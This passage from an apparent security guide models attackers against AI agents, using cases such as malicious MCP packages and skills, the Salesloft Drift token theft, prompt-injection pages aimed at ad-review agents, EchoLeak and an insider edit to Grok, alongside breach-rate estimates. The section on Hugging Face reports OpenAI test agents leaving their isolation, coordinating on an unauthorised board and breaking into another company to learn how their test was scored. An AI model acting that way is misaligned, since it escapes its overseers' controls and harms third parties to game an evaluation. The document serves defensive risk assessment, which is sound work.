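Both men used ordinary sentences, and both chatbots could only produce text. The same approach would cost the furniture shop money if it worked on its returns agent, which can pay out £200 at a time. These two cases became known because the customers wanted people to see them. Someone who talks an agent into a refund has good reason to keep quiet, so public cases are better evidence about people seeking attention than about people seeking money.

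### Dishonest suppliers

A supplier does not need to trick anyone at the moment of use, because the organisation has already installed the supplier's product. Most of the documented attacks aimed to steal credentials, cryptocurrency or correspondence, and the effort involved varies widely.

The publisher of postmark-mcp was a patient attacker. The package, which developers downloaded from the public software registry npm, let an agent send email through a service called Postmark. It was an MCP server, a tool built to the Model Context Protocol, which is a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Koi, a security company, found that the package worked properly for fifteen versions. The sixteenth added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled.

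In this attack, the agent asked the tool to send an email. The tool sent it to an extra recipient as well, which the agent could not see, and reported success. The attack involved no prompt injection, so a filter for prompt injection would not have caught it.

Koi used the package's 1,500 weekly downloads to estimate how many emails were stolen. It assumed that a fifth of the downloads were in active use, at about 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi calls these figures guesses, and it sells a service that checks such packages. The evidence for the hidden copying is much stronger than the evidence for the number of victims.

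The publisher's motive is less clear. Koi describes him as a software engineer using his real name, with a history of legitimate projects, and wonders whether he had money trouble or received an offer. Postmark says that it had no involvement and had never published an MCP server on npm, and that a malicious actor impersonated it and used the fifteen clean versions to build trust. The stolen emails went to a domain that seemed to be another of the publisher's projects, and when Koi contacted him, he deleted the package without replying. This makes a dishonest supplier more likely than a hijacked account, but doesn't prove it. Under either company's explanation, a customer who reviewed the package only before installing it would have approved a clean version.

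Attackers need far less patience to use malicious skills, which are add-ons made up of written instructions, often with scripts. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Koi had audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The attackers would advertise a skill for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising videos, but its instructions called for a "prerequisite" that was really a program for stealing data from Macs.

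*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains why the campaign was easy to run. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, and ClawHub did not tie accounts to verified identities. The attackers chose names close to those of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. Their programs collected passwords, wallet data and the keys that let software use paid AI models. By 5 February, the security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

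Later studies found much lower proportions of malicious skills. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 66,157 skills from ClawHub and confirmed 627 (0.9 percent) as malicious. They built a scanner that analyses a skill's instructions and scripts together, then ran the suspicious skills and checked them by hand. In a controlled test, the scanner caught about 95 percent of malicious skills, but a fifth of the skills it flagged were harmless, so the manual check was needed to rule out false positives.

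Zhao and colleagues also cite a scan by the security company Snyk, which confirmed that 76 of 3,984 skills were malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports the same 76 and explains that staff did not have time to review everything their detectors flagged. Staff also counted a skill again each time someone republished it under another name. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender put the share of malicious skills at about 17 percent in OpenClaw's first weeks.

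| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, first weeks of OpenClaw | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| Koi, early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Snyk, early 2026 | 3,984, from ClawHub and a second marketplace | 76 confirmed by hand | 2% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 1% |

The marketplace grew more than twentyfold between Koi's audit and that of Zhao and colleagues, and each group used its own definition and standard of proof, so the falling shares don't mean that attackers gave up. None of the counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill, which is hard to find out because attackers faked download numbers.

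Counting malicious skills also exaggerates the number of attackers. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that 81 percent came from two accounts. A few people with automated publishing can still do plenty of harm.

Prompt injection was nearly absent from those 703 skills. Most impersonated trusted software that the agent or its user was supposed to install. Guo and colleagues then made 3,214 more malicious skills to cover attacks that criminals had not tried, and kept only those that did harm when a real agent ran them in an isolated test environment. Attacks through program code worked in 94.5 percent of attempts, compared with 75.8 percent for attacks through written instructions. The difference may explain why criminals stay with code, which they already know from older malware.

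The manufactured skills are demonstrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen, but they are useful for testing detection tools. When Guo and colleagues scored twelve tools only on the skills found in public, VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus scanners, ranked first. On the full set, which includes the manufactured skills, it ranked near the bottom. A team that tests its defences only against attacks already found in public can easily choose the wrong scanner.

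Even a malicious skill found in public may not be the work of a criminal. Zhao and colleagues describe one that edits presentations and then requires running a "backup" script, which uploads the finished file to an outside server. The instructions and the script each look routine, since plenty of honest software uploads files, and the attack is visible only when someone reads the two together. The server's address contains the word "skillject", which a thief would be unlikely to choose, so this skill could be a researcher's test.

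People who publish malicious skills hold a supplier's position but behave like opportunists, stealing from whoever installs the skill. An organisation that lets staff install skills from a public marketplace should therefore expect these attacks to be about as untargeted as spam. The ClawHub figures are poor evidence about attacks by suppliers under contract, whose owners the organisation can name and sue.

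### Compromised suppliers

Somebody broke into the systems of Salesloft, an honest supplier of sales software. Its product Drift, which CyberScoop describes as a third-party AI chat agent for sales, talks to visitors on a customer's website. Drift connects to the customer's other systems using OAuth tokens it holds, which are stored keys that let one program into another without a password.

The attacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store program code, sometime between March and June 2025. According to the company, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker then downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the systems behind Drift, before getting into Drift's cloud environment and taking its customers' tokens.

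*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to at least 18 August, the attacker used tokens for Drift's Salesforce connection to export large amounts of data from Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. The attacker then searched this data for passwords and access keys for other systems. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens for Drift's email connection to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens for the Salesforce connection on 20 August. Larsen told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

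None of these accounts describes anyone manipulating Drift's language model. The attacker wanted the agent's tokens and could use them without the agent. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Testing Drift with thousands of hostile chat messages would not have reduced a customer's exposure. Narrower token permissions would have helped, because the attacker could take only what each token gave access to.

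The case also shows why it matters to distinguish a compromised supplier from a dishonest one. Checking Salesloft's ownership and reputation would have revealed nothing, since Salesloft was a victim too. Its customers could instead have asked how it protected its code and how long its tokens stayed valid. One break-in gave the attacker access to hundreds of customers at once, so an organisation could lose data even if no attacker was interested in it specifically.

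### Targeted outsiders

For Salesloft, the same events were a targeted attack. An outsider chose the company and spent months inside its systems before stealing from its customers. The attacker wanted credentials and went after the place where an AI product kept the most of them. Salesloft needed to plan for a targeted external attacker, while its customers needed to plan for a compromised vendor, so the type of attacker a team plans for depends on whose deployment it is protecting.

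Attacks that manipulate the model are harder to confirm. Unit 42 came closest with a page it first reported in December 2025, which advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 separate injection attempts, all meant to persuade an AI system that reviews adverts to approve the scam. Some were invisible to human readers, some were in several languages, and the attacker had labelled the layers in the page's code. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack succeeded against a working ad-checking agent.

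The scammer doesn't fit neatly into either outsider archetype. They had the skill of a targeted attacker, but a targeted attacker by definition chooses one organisation, and as far as anyone can tell, this page was aimed at ad reviewers in general. A platform that reviews adverts with an AI agent should assume that skilled fraudsters will send it material like this, however it classifies them.

Unit 42 notes that job applicants have hidden "hire me" prompts in their CVs, and that researchers have hidden text in academic papers to win favourable reviews. An applicant has chosen a specific employer to target, but hiding a line of white text on a white page takes little effort, and most applicants won't come back with a better version. Persistence matters more than targeting for the choice of defences here, because filters for known wording will stop many people who try once but do much less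 against somebody who keeps rewriting.

EchoLeak, which often appears in lists of attacks on agents, was a demonstration. In June 2025, the security company Aim disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and files, send internal data to an outsider without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Microsoft's story of the finance agent and the hostile invoice describes a similar scenario with no actual victim.

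EchoLeak provides no estimate of how many people attack agents by email. Web scans can't provide one either, because an email written for one company's assistant reaches only that company, which may not notice the attack or may choose not to disclose it. A lack of reports therefore doesn't prove that targeted injections are rare. The Salesloft case gives teams a more definite reason for concern, because it shows that a patient attacker will go after an agent's credentials if getting them is easier than manipulating the agent.

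### Insiders

Insiders need the least effort because they already have a login and often know what the agent can do. They usually target its instructions, its data or the extra permissions it holds. Their motive could be money, a grievance or sometimes a political opinion.

In one public example from May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

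xAI did not name the person, so their motive remains unknown, and its promise only implies that it was an employee. Even so, the mechanism is the one that the furniture shop faces with its three instruction editors. The public noticed the change to Grok because the results were bizarre. An insider who added a rule approving refunds for one address would produce results that looked perfectly ordinary.

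The other insider attack that concerns security teams is an employee using an agent's wider permissions to do something their own don't allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's example of the deleted firewall logs and Microsoft's example of the forbidden file are both hypothetical scenarios. They show that the attack is possible but aren't evidence that employees have carried it out.

Such cases would also be hard to recognise afterwards. If the agent deletes the logs with its own account, the system records the deletion as the agent's action. Unless the organisation keeps a record of the request and who made it, an investigator could mistake a deliberate theft for a malfunction. An insider who changes the agent's instructions, by contrast, leaves an altered file as evidence.

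### The attack on Hugging Face

A large group of OpenAI's own AI agents was probably responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI reached its conclusion about the agents four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

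OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability at the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their aim was mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

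This was an outside attack for Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it was a case of its own agents going wrong, which the four archetypes deliberately leave out. Other organisations may need a separate archetype for somebody else's AI agents. They can assess this by comparing those agents with the four archetypes on the attributes that define each one.

| Attribute | Targeted external attacker on the returns agent | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
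|---|---|---|
| Access | Outsider | Outsider |
| Goal | Refunds and customer records | Information about how a test was scored |
| Skill | Adept | Enough to break into a technology company |
| Resources | A small team | About 700 agents |
| Persistence | Until refunds no longer cover the effort | An attack lasting three days |
| Human motive | Organisational gain | None of Casey's ten fits well |

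Only the last row, motive, clearly departs from the existing archetype, and motive doesn't change what a defence has to withstand. A stolen password gives a program the same access as it gives a human thief, and blocking that access stops both. A targeted external attacker is an outsider who has chosen the organisation and will spend effort on attacking it. OpenAI's agents meet that definition if the attacker doesn't have to be a person.

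Motive matters for estimating likelihood, as Casey came to accept, and the case for a fifth archetype is stronger on this point. Thieves go where there is money, so nobody working from their habits would have predicted a break-in by attackers who wanted to know how their test was marked. Prosecution and bad publicity may not deter an agent either. However, an agent has an operator who can switch it off, and a criminal gang usually has no equivalent.

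Giving AI attackers a separate archetype would create a worse problem, because AI agents do not all attack from the same position. A customer's agent could try simple tricks on the returns agent to get a better refund. A supplier's agent could reach the returns agent through the tracking tool, and another of the shop's own agents might have the same access as an employee. Grouping them all as "AI attackers" would hide how each one gets in, which determines the defence.

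A team can keep the four archetypes and note beside each one that the attacker may be a person or an AI agent. It should estimate separately how often people and agents attack, because crime figures describe only people. It should also check any defence that relies on human limits. The furniture shop's £200 cap works fairly well against a fraudster who returns the next day with better wording, but the shop would also need a daily limit on total refunds if several hundred agents asked at once.

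## Starting from industry breach data

Documented cases show what attackers have done, but not how often a furniture shop should expect each type. To estimate that, the team needs to start from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a comparable group. Attacks on agents are still too few and too unevenly reported to provide one, so the nearest substitute is data on breaches at organisations in the same sector.

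### Six sectors compared

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches. Almost a hundred organisations contributed records, including police forces, forensic firms and cyber insurers. Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which data is known to have reached an unauthorised party. An attack that only knocks a website offline is therefore an incident but not a breach.

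Verizon classifies those who cause breaches as external, internal or partner actors. Internal actors are employees, contractors and interns, and partners are suppliers and other business associates. The table gives the figures for six sectors. "Information" covers publishers, software companies, telecoms and similar businesses.

| Sector | Breaches | External | Internal | Motives | Third party involved |
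|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 806 | 99% | 1% | Financial 85%, espionage 19% | 68% |
| Public administration | 2,410 | 56% | 44% | Financial 69%, espionage 33%, ideology 2% | 36% |
| Utilities | 597 | 97% | 3% | Espionage 71%, financial 36% | Not listed |
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 88% | 12% | Financial 98%, espionage 3% | 34% |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 81% | 19% | Financial 99%, espionage 2% | 32% |
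| Information | 1,099 | 89% | 11% | Financial 84%, espionage 16%, ideology 2% | Not listed |
| All sectors | 22,625 | 88% | 12% | Mostly financial | 48% |

The "external" column does not match the two kinds of outsider, "internal" does not match the insider, and "third party" does not match the vendor, each for a different reason. Even if the columns did match these archetypes, the percentages would not be likelihoods.

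### From a share to a yearly rate

The 1% in the retail row does not mean that a retailer has a 1% chance of an insider breach. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, calls this a common mistake. An attack enters the dataset only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, and a sufficiently detailed record reached a contributor. The share describes the make-up of those breaches, and a team still needs to know how often breaches happen:

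yearly rate for one archetype = sector's yearly chance of a breach × archetype's share of breaches

Suppose a retailer has a 10% chance of a breach this year. Out of 10,000 retailers, 1,000 will have one. If insiders cause 1% of breaches, they cause 10 of those 1,000, so a retailer's chance of a breach caused by an insider is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1% a year.

This multiplication counts a company with three breaches in a year as having one. If breaches occur independently at an average of r per year, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−r). A 10% chance then corresponds to an average of 0.105 breaches a year, and the difference from 0.10 is small enough to ignore. For a very large company with a 50% chance, the average is 0.69, and the team should use that instead of 0.50.

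The result is an incident rate, the number of successful attacks per year by one archetype. It equals attempts per year times the chance that an attempt succeeds, and breach data gives only the product. A rate of 0.1% could mean that one retailer in a thousand employs a thief who always succeeds. It could also mean that one in ten employs a thief and existing controls stop 99% of them. A team that wrongly assumes the first explanation might remove the controls that keep the rate low.

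### How often organisations have incidents

The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the research firm Cyentia Institute, estimates each sector's chance of at least one significant incident in the next year. It draws mainly on a database of over 150,000 incidents compiled from breach disclosures, company filings and lawsuits. For a typical organisation, the estimated chance is 9.3%, up from 2.5% in 2008. Multiplying the study's sector figures by the actor shares gives these rates.

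| Sector | Yearly chance of an incident | External rate | Internal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 7.3% | 7.2% | 0.07% |
| Public administration | 10.9% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Utilities | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Finance and insurance | 6.8% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Healthcare | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Information | 8.4% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

These rates are probably too high. Nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide, so Cyentia Institute divides by the number already in its incident database. If 93 of 1,000 organisations in the database have an incident this year, this method gives a rate of 9.3%. But if another 9,000 comparable organisations have never had an incident, the true rate is 0.93%. Cyentia accepts that its method leaves out some very secure or lucky firms. It argues that organisations prone to future incidents have probably had one already, and that a cautious estimate suits risk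 management.

Cyentia counts incidents, including attacks that only disrupt a service, while the actor shares cover breaches. This difference matters most in finance, where only 1,300 of the 3,809 incidents in Verizon's data were confirmed breaches.

The estimate also depends on the organisation's size. Cyentia Institute puts the chance for organisations with revenue under $10 million at 0.60 times the overall median, and for those above $100 billion at 3.46 times. Multiplying 9.3% by 0.60 gives a small furniture shop a chance of about 5.6%. An earlier Cyentia study, which Claims Journal (2020) reported, put the chance of a breach at 2% for small and mid-sized companies and at about half for the 250 largest in the United States. The shop could reasonably start from either 2% or 5.6%.

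Even within the 2025 study, the order of the sectors depends on which chart a team uses. Manufacturing has the highest yearly chance of the eight sectors in the main chart, at 11.2%, but is close to the median in an appendix that compares more sectors. Finance ranks below retail in the main chart and above it in the appendix, so a gap as small as the one between 7.3% and 6.8% is too weak to support an argument.

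Errors in the yearly chance matter a great deal when a team compares the cost of a defence with the losses it would prevent. They matter less when the team is ranking archetypes for one organisation, because halving the chance halves every rate and leaves the order unchanged.

### Why most "internal" breaches are not attacks

On the figures above, a government office is more than sixty times as likely as a retailer to have an internal breach. Much of that difference comes from misdirected letters and emails. Verizon's internal category includes people who cause a breach by accident, and errors account for 31% of breaches in public administration. In 88% of those errors, somebody sent information to the wrong recipient.

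Subtracting the errors from the 44% internal share leaves about 13% for deliberate misuse. Most of that misuse is data mishandling rather than theft. Verizon puts mishandling at 82% of the sector's misuse, including cases where people send files through an unapproved channel for convenience. The other 18% is privilege abuse, in which people use legitimate access for an improper purpose, typically personal benefit. Privilege abuse is the closest match to the insider archetype and accounts for about 2.3% of the sector's breaches (18% of 13%).

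| What the team counts | Share of public-administration breaches | Yearly rate at a 10.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All internal breaches | 44% | 4.8% |
| Deliberate misuse | About 13% | About 1.4% |
| Privilege abuse | About 2.3% | About 0.3% |

The subtraction is crude, because one breach can have several causes and some data mishandling may be theft. Still, it reduces the estimate by a factor of almost twenty.

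A team in another sector can start with the figures for privilege misuse across the whole dataset. Verizon recorded 766 such breaches, or 3.4% of the total, compared with 1,750 caused by errors. Convenience was the motive in 60% of the misuse breaches. A typical example is an employee who emails company data to a private account to work from home. That employee breaks a rule deliberately but isn't attacking anyone, so the team should leave such cases out.

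This reduces the malicious insider share to about 1.4% of all breaches, assuming that cases with no recorded motive divide the same way. If the yearly chance of any breach is 9.3%, the yearly chance of one by a malicious insider is about 0.13%. Verizon also charts breaches by pattern within each industry, so the team should replace the general misuse figure with its own sector's. The malicious insider share can't exceed the sector's share for all internal causes, so a retailer should not use 1.4% when internal causes make up only 1% of retail breaches.

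The Cyentia Institute's records support a low estimate for insider misuse. Among the institute's nine kinds of incident, insider misuse has never ranked higher than fourth in the past fifteen years, and its share of incidents has fallen.

Both datasets probably miss many insiders, however. Someone who uses access that the job requires is hard to detect, as Verizon acknowledges, and an employer may prefer to dismiss a dishonest employee quietly. Verizon's chapter on North Korean IT workers describes one group that breach data can miss. These workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs, mostly to raise money through their wages. The researchers estimate that they have used about 15,000 identities, with three to five per worker, which implies 3,000 to 5,000 people. Employers do not have to disclose that they hired one, and a worker who only collects a salary causes no breach to count.

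### Suppliers as a route and as a culprit

Third parties had some part in 68% of retail breaches, which looks like a good reason to treat suppliers as attackers. But Verizon counts a third party as involved in any of these situations:

- The attacker got in through a flaw or a back door in a supplier's software.
- A supplier was holding the organisation's data when someone stole it, whether by breaking into the supplier or by using the customer's own stolen account there.
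- The attacker broke into a supplier and used its connection or credentials to reach the organisation.

The supplier can be honest in every situation that Verizon counts as a third-party breach. If a retailer fails to install a security update for its accounting software and an attacker exploits the flaw, the breach counts as third-party, even if the supplier released the update months earlier. The Salesloft break-in also counts. Verizon uses it as an example of two situations at once, since the attackers stole keys from one supplier and data from another.

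Verizon separately records who caused each breach, and names a partner only if the partner initiated it. Such breaches were relatively uncommon, and none of the six sector summaries lists partners among the culprits. A share below half a percent would round to zero, so partners may still have initiated a few breaches in those sectors. Retail's yearly chance of a breach is 7.3%, so a half-percent share would put the yearly chance of a partner-initiated breach at about 0.04%.

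Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) reached a similar conclusion from the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations at once. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. The costliest incidents usually spread through trusted access or shared data rather than a partner's malice.

A compromised vendor is a much more likely problem, though the published figures allow only a rough estimate. Attackers exploited a software flaw to get in in 42% of retail breaches. If all of those count towards the 68%, about 26% remain for the other situations, which is a yearly rate of about 1.9%. This estimate is inflated by customer accounts that were stolen without breaking into the supplier, but it also misses suppliers that were themselves breached through a software flaw.

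How common an attack method appears can depend heavily on the data source. Cyentia Institute compared its database with incidents that Feedly, a threat-monitoring service, had gathered largely from media coverage. Both used a narrow definition of supply-chain compromise that leaves out many third-party breaches. Supply-chain compromise ranked last of nine ways into an organisation in Cyentia's database in 2024, but third in Feedly's collection. Cyentia suspects that journalists are keener to look for a supplier's role than companies are to mention it in official reports. A team that follows the news will therefore expect more of these attacks than one that reads company disclosures. Nobody knows which source is more accurate.

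### Outsiders and their motives

The external share combines people who chose the organisation with people who attacked whatever was easiest. Ransomware gangs, which lock up or steal data and demand payment, belong mostly to the second group. Ransomware was present in 48% of breaches, and eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that many of these campaigns look for any organisation with stolen passwords, unpatched software or weak security. So if 99% of a retailer's breaches are external, the share from attackers who chose that retailer is smaller.

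Motive helps separate the two, since spies usually care whose data they get. Espionage accounts for 71% of breaches in utilities and only 3% in finance. If a utility has a 4.5% chance of a breach each year, its yearly chance of an espionage breach is about 3.2%. This figure only approximates the rate for the targeted archetype, because it leaves out criminals who choose a victim for money and includes spies who break into many organisations through a shared supplier.

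A team cannot add the motive percentages together, because Verizon can record several motives for one breach. In utilities, espionage and financial gain add up to 107%, so at least 7% of breaches had both motives, and the overlap could be much larger. At most 29% were financial without any espionage. The percentages also cover only breaches with a recorded motive, which in public administration were 1,201 of 2,410.

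One breach can also appear in several columns. Verizon describes how the Chinese state hacking group Silk Typhoon got into the US Treasury through a software flaw in an outside company's cloud support service. The attacker was external, the motive was espionage and a third party was involved, so adding up the rates for all archetypes would count this breach more than once.

Industry breach data hardly covers opportunistic customers. Someone who talks the furniture shop's returns agent into a £200 refund has taken money, not data, so no breach has occurred. The customer who made DPD's chatbot swear didn't cause a breach either. The team should write "no data" beside this archetype, not "0%", and start from the shop's own refund fraud instead.

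### Reporting rules, small samples and old data

Sectors differ in what they must disclose as well as in who attacks them. Government bodies must often report more kinds of incident, and in more detail, than private companies. Verizon also gets its government cases from relatively few contributors, which makes the results more open to bias. Cyentia Institute attributes the public sector's high incident frequency to disclosure rules. Strict reporting may therefore have raised both numbers that are multiplied to get the 4.8% internal rate, which would compound the distortion.

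Data collection can hide an attacker archetype as well as exaggerate it. Verizon lists 7,152 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses and attributes 100% of them to external actors. It is hard to believe that no employee of a small business stole or mishandled data all year. More likely, small businesses seldom report such cases, while ransomware gangs publicise their own victims. Verizon expanded its bulk collection of extortion and ransomware data for the 2026 edition and warns that ransomware may be overrepresented. Each extra ransomware case lowers the share of breaches attributed to insiders, even if the number of dishonest employees stays the same.

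Some percentages also depend on very few cases. Retail's 1% internal share represents about eight breaches, so eight more would double it. The overall margin of error for breaches is at most 0.9 percentage points, but it is wider for any single sector. This margin covers only chance variation, not bias in what gets reported.

Shares can change sharply from one edition of a breach report to the next. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that espionage accounted for about 20% of manufacturing breaches in Verizon's 2025 report, up from 3% the year before. In 2026 the figure was 15%. Internal actors' share of finance breaches fell from 22% to 12% in a year, and espionage's share of retail breaches rose from 9% to 19%. Such shifts may reflect changes in attackers' habits, but they can also come from a change in who contributes data or from a single large campaign.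 A team should compare several years before relying on one figure.

The breaches in the 2026 report took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, so they include nothing from the past year. The report also counts breaches of organisations by any route, so a company that lost data through an old web server counts the same as one whose agent emailed data to a stranger. An agent could raise the rate for an archetype by opening a new channel, as the building firm's assistant does for anyone who can send an invoice. It could also lower the rate if it replaces twenty employees who had access to the same records. The breach data do not measure the size of either effect.

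### A first estimate for a retailer

With those corrections, a retailer deploying an agent could begin with the following figures, all based on a 7.3% yearly chance.

| Archetype | Nearest published figure | Starting rate per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted external attacker | Espionage motive, 19% | About 1.4% | Leaves out targeted thieves |
| Malicious vendor | Partner as culprit, too few to list | Below 0.1% | Rests on an absence of recorded cases |
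| Compromised vendor | Third-party breaches beyond software flaws, about 26% | About 2% | Mixes broken-into suppliers with stolen customer accounts |
| Insider | All internal breaches, 1% | At most about 0.1% | Rests on about eight cases, many perhaps accidental |
| Opportunistic consumer-facing attacker | None | No estimate | Cheap tricks for refunds are not data breaches |

The decimals suggest more precision than the data allows. A band such as "below 0.1%" or "1% to 5%", recorded with its source and year, would be more honest. The organisation's own incidents, or intelligence about active attackers, should readily override an estimate this weak. A low rate can't justify leaving an archetype out of scope, because it may reflect poor reporting or good defences, and a rare attack can still be ruinous.

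Breach data is more useful for showing that one sector's list of attackers doesn't suit another. The gap between utilities and finance on espionage, 71% against 3%, is four times as large as the one-year swing in manufacturing, so reporting noise is unlikely to explain all of it. A water company that copied a bank's list would prepare for thieves and might never consider a spy who wants to stay hidden for years. The groups behind the attacks also differ. In the Feedly data that Cyentia Institute used, none of the three groups linked to the most public-sector incidents in 2024 was in the top three for finance or healthcare.

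## Adjusting for threat intelligence

Breach data describes the average organisation in a sector over a past year. Threat intelligence is evidence about who is attacking whom, why and how. It can show that one organisation differs from the average, or that attackers have changed their habits since then. It comes from vendors' reports, government warnings, alerts from other companies in the same sector, and AI developers' accounts of how criminals use their models. Most of it concerns attacks on other organisations, so the team has to decide how much each one should change the estimate for its own agent.

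### Capability, intent and targeting

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US government's standards agency, rates attackers on three scales. Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunities to attack. Intent covers what the attacker wants to do and how much they care about avoiding detection. Targeting measures how narrowly and persistently they pursue a particular organisation. The table shortens NIST's definitions.

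| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very limited expertise and resources | Disrupt, take over or deface systems, without caring about detection | May have no particular organisation in mind |
| Low | Limited expertise and resources | Get sensitive information or disrupt systems, without caring about detection | Picks a class of valuable organisations, then looks for easy targets within it |
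| Moderate | Enough for several successful attacks | Get or change specific information from a foothold inside, while trying to stay hidden | Uses public information to pursue specific valuable organisations |
| High | Sophisticated; several coordinated attacks | Hamper critical work, now or later, while trying hard to stay hidden | Adds its own reconnaissance, and focuses on particular functions and staff |
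| Very high | Very sophisticated and well resourced; continuous coordinated attacks | Cripple or destroy a core function, hiding only as far as that helps | Also goes after the organisation's suppliers and partners |

The two kinds of outsider differ most clearly in targeting. Someone who pastes the same trick into every shop's chat window rates very low on targeting, while someone who buys a lamp to find out how the furniture shop's agent handles order notes rates at least moderate. An attacker at the top of the scale also goes after the target's suppliers, so a single determined outsider can also expose the target to a compromised vendor.

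The other two scales fit agents less well. The intent scale covers information and disruption, so a thief who only wants refunds has no obvious place on it. The capability scale combines skill and opportunity in a single rating. An administrator who edits the invoice assistant's instructions may have little technical skill but an almost perfect opportunity, and a single rating would hide one or the other. NIST's list of attacker types is more helpful because it includes privileged insiders, a category that covers the administrator missing from Chu's scale of positions.

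NIST also assigns the levels ranges on a 100-point scale. Moderate runs from 21 to 79, for example, and high from 80 to 95. These numbers are not probabilities, and NIST notes that even its "likelihood" is a score rather than a likelihood in the statistical sense.

Averaging the three ratings would also be a mistake. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart use the same three characteristics in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* and point out that many adversaries show a mixture of levels. The ratings also affect the incident rate differently, since intent and targeting mainly affect how many attempts to expect, while capability mainly affects how many succeed.

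### Working through one report

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, discuss an espionage campaign that their employer, Anthropic, disclosed in November 2025. The attacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, connected the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to open-source hacking tools. The agent then carried out many stages of the break-ins itself, from reconnaissance to stealing data. The attacker compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

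Several coordinated successes suggest high capability. The attacker wanted information, so intent is moderate. Targeting is at least moderate if the attacker chose those victims deliberately, but low if they tried a whole class of organisations and got into the weakest.

These ratings describe the attacker and are the same for every reader, but how the report affects an estimate depends on the deployment. The table compares the building firm's invoice assistant with an agent that schedules pump repairs for a water company. The water company's engineers log in remotely, and the agent holds credentials for the pump records.

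| Question | Building firm's invoice assistant | Water company's repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who was attacked? | Governments and critical infrastructure | Governments and critical infrastructure |
| Is this deployment alike? | No | Yes, water supply is critical infrastructure |
| Does it have the channel used? | Partly: a stolen login opens the shared drive and the configuration | Yes: remote logins and stored credentials |
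| How good is the source? | Good on the attacker's methods, weaker on the victims | The same |
| Should the estimate for targeted outsiders change? | Stay | Rise a little |

The attacker used Claude as a tool in this campaign, and the report doesn't describe anyone injecting instructions into a victim's agent. It therefore gives the water company no reason to expect more hostile emails. Any increase in expected attacks applies only to break-ins through logins and software flaws.

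Anthropic is a good source on what the attacker asked Claude to do, because it could examine the attacker's account directly, but a weaker one on what happened inside the victims' networks. It also sells Claude, and it can see only attackers who use Claude.

NIST has a separate scale for how relevant a reported attack is:

- Confirmed: the organisation has seen it.
- Expected: its peers or partners have seen it.
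- Anticipated: a trusted source has reported it.
- Predicted: a trusted source has predicted it.
- Possible: a somewhat credible source has described it.

The campaign is "anticipated" for the building firm. It would be "expected" for the water company if other water companies were among the victims. The scale sensibly ranks a peer's experience above a stranger's report, because a peer probably has similar systems and enemies.

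The size of the increase still takes judgement, but the team can make the judgement visible with a short calculation:

new estimate = p × higher rate + (1 − p) × old rate

Here p is the team's confidence that the report reflects a real change for organisations like its own. Based on breach data, a utility's yearly chance of an espionage breach was about 3.2%. If the water company thinks there is a 30% chance that the true rate has doubled to 6.4%, its new estimate is 0.3 × 6.4% + 0.7 × 3.2%, or about 4.2%. That is still in the 1% to 5% band, and one report will often not move an estimate out of its band.

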